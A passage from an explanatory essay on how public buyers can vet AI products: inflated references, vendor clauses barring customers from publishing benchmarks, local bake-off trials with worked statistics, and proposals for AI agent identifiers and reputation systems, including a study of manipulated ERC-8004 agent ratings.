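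Referees also have reasons to be generous. Refapp's *New research*, a post by a company that sells reference-checking software, describes experiments with more than 1,700 managers in the United States and Britain. Managers rated employees more favourably in a reference than in private, partly because they saw an employee's performance as a reflection on their own management. An official who chose an AI product and defended its budget could easily see the product's performance as a reflection on themselves.

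The most useful study for buyers is a randomised experiment in the public schools of Spokane, Washington. In *Improving Hiring Decisions*, Goldhaber and Grout (2024) asked referees to rate teaching applicants on a scale with extra categories at the top, such as the best 1%, 5% and 10%. More than half of the overall ratings put the applicant in the top 5%, which can't be true of most applicants. The ratings still predicted how well teachers later performed and added to what the district already knew.

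Goldhaber and Grout showed hiring managers the ratings for a random half of the applicants and found little evidence that this improved the managers' assessments or choices. Inflated references can therefore contain useful information that buyers fail to use. A buyer of AI could ask customers to rank a product against others they have used, and decide before calling which answers would rule it out. It is unknown whether this would work as well for software, because an AI system may behave differently with a new employer's settings and applicants, whereas a teacher's habits carry over to a new school.

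Researchers at the University of Michigan published how Epic's sepsis model had performed in their own hospital, so other hospitals could learn from it without calling for a reference. By contrast, auditors in New York said that some employers had paid for bias audits of their hiring tools and then declined to post them. These cases can't show how often customers pass on bad news, because customers who stay silent usually leave no record.

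### Contracts that restrict what customers can share

A customer may want to help but be unable to, because vendors' terms sometimes forbid customers to publish test results. Database companies have used such terms since the 1980s, and programmers call them DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose tests embarrassed Oracle.

Some AI companies also restrict what customers can disclose about a product's performance. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks terms of service, customers of Nvidia's NIM software need written permission to share performance results externally, apart from an exception that Nvidia defines in a separate document. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Luma AI, which makes video generators, bans customers from publishing benchmarks. Luma's customers might still be free to discuss their results in a private phone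 call, but Nvidia's might need permission first.

The tracker labels the Luma clause as a type found on 281 of 352 platforms, but that figure is not a good estimate of how common these bans are. The same page counts 4,244 other provisions of that type, about 15 per platform, so the category is probably much broader than these bans.

Amazon's cloud service has more open terms, which ConductAtlas quotes. Customers may publish tests if they include everything needed to repeat them and let Amazon test the customers' products in return. The first condition helps readers, but the second could discourage a customer that competes with Amazon, though it wouldn't deter a city government.

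Vendors have some reason to restrict publication, since a careless test can damage a good product's reputation. Requiring customers to publish their methods would address that problem without silencing them. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids review bans that standard contracts impose on individuals, but it doesn't protect an employer that negotiated its contract with a vendor.

Public agencies are often better references than companies, because public records laws may require them to release contracts, emails and test reports, though usually not trade secrets. The city's office should ask each reference whether its contract limits what it can say, and ask the vendor to waive any such limit in writing. The office should also keep the right, in its own contract, to share its results with other buyers. That right would fit well in the GovAI Coalition's standard contract clauses,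 which the coalition released in March 2024 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), because a vendor can more easily refuse one city than several hundred agencies.

### Trying the product on local data

Buyers can avoid many of these problems by testing the product on their own cases. One way is a bake-off, in which competing products process the same cases. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends bake-offs, pilots, and sandboxes (closed environments where a failure can't affect the public).

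Testing each product on the same cases makes a small trial more informative. Suppose two résumé screeners process the same 400 applications, and product A judges 340 correctly and product B 320. Both are right on 290, only A is right on 50, and only B on 30. If the products were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 about one time in 30. If each equally good product had instead processed a different 400 applications, chance would produce a gap of five percentage points or more roughly one time in 15.

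The office also has to decide what counts as correct. If it uses its recruiters' past decisions as the standard, a product that copies the recruiters' biases will score well. It is better to have several people assess the applications again, with names removed and without seeing the software's scores.

A trial can show that a product that worked elsewhere doesn't work locally. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested established models on patients in Maryland and Florida. One model, from the federal agency that runs Medicare, performed poorly in both states without retraining. Retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced the differences between groups. Results also varied widely between hospitals, so even a sincere recommendation from a hospital in the same state could have misled a buyer.

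| | Reference checks | Local trial |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Other customers' | The buyer's own |
| Rare failures | Can turn up, if customers recorded them | Usually missed |
| Bias | Known only if a customer measured it | Measurable, with enough cases |
| Updates, support and broken promises | Customers have seen them | Too short to show them |
| Main way a vendor can interfere | Choosing the references, silencing customers | Giving the trial special attention or a better version |

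A trial of 300 applications without a serious failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, by the rule of three. Ten customers who have processed 300,000 applications between them could know of much rarer failures. It therefore makes sense to call references before the trial and use their answers to design it. If a former customer mentions that the software misread foreign transcripts, the office can include 50 such transcripts in the trial. The office should also have the vendor commit to delivering the version that was tested.

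### Identifiers and ratings for AI agents

Phoning earlier customers takes too long when one company's AI agent has to decide within seconds whether to buy from another's. Researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers that link to their records. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares these to aircraft tail numbers, which can be used to look up an aircraft's history of incidents and maintenance.

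Their proposal would give each *instance* of a system, roughly one chat session or one running agent, a unique identifier. The identifier would come with information such as a system card, safety certificates or a link to earlier incidents. Those incidents could concern the instance, its user, the whole system, or something narrower, such as all incidents involving hospitals and one dated version of GPT-4. This narrower record is close to what a careful buyer wants from a reference. Since a new chat session has no past, the system version's record would usually be more informative than the instance's.

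These links need stable records to point to. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives each incident a permanent identifier and records how the agent was built, what went wrong and what controls were in place. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that businesses could require an ID before dealing with an agent, but warns that IDs could also help attackers target particular agents and their users.

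Chan and colleagues discuss how an attacker might alter an ID, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures can help prevent this. But a signature shows only who wrote the record, not whether the writer listed every incident. A signed list compiled by the deployer is still self-reported evidence. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people, and would not shut out agents that lack an ID.

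Other proposals rely on ratings from those who have dealt with the agent. In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent that has received a service issues a signed statement about how well the provider performed, and these statements accumulate under the provider's identifier.

ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is already a large system of this kind. It lets anyone register agents and rate them on public blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied it on three blockchains until mid-May. They found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings, but only 3% to 15% of the agents on each blockchain had a valid registration file listing at least one working service.

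The ratings were nearly worthless as references. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The ratings also had no common scale, so one reviewer could enter 5 for excellent and another 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its average to zero.

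Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would not solve the problem. Raising an average from m to a target t takes n × (t − m)/(100 − t) perfect ratings, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 would need 20 perfect ratings to reach 90. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, a rating cost about a quarter of a cent, so those 20 would cost around five cents.

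An agent's owner can't rate it from the same account, but can open other accounts to do so. To look for such ratings, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged groups of reviewers with the same first funder.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents left with no ratings after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
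| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A shared funding source suggests that accounts are linked but doesn't prove it, because unrelated people may receive their first funds from the same exchange. Many of the flagged accounts also rated long series of agents with the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. ERC-8004's designers did warn against using unfiltered averages and expected others to build filters.

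Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting the influence of each source of funds, and tying each rating to a verified payment or task. Verification would help, but an owner could still pay their own agent through a second account and then give it a good rating. *AgentValve* (2026) would instead limit a group's influence to the amount of trust that honest agents outside the group have placed in it, so adding fake members would not increase the group's influence.

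None of this stops an owner from abandoning a bad record and registering again. On Ethereum, almost half of the agents were registered in batches, with up to 182 in one transaction. ERC-8004 identities can also change hands, so an owner could buy one with a good record. The economists Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when people can easily change names, others have to treat newcomers with suspicion, which disadvantages honest newcomers. Tying records to the company legally responsible for an agent would make bad records harder to escape, though a determined owner could set up a new company.

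Vendors rename themselves and their products, often for innocent reasons. The company behind ShotSpotter became SoundThinking in 2023, and Google renamed its chatbot Bard to Gemini in 2024. The city's personnel office should ask the résumé vendor for every earlier name of the company and the product, and add customers who bought under those names to the list from which it chooses references.
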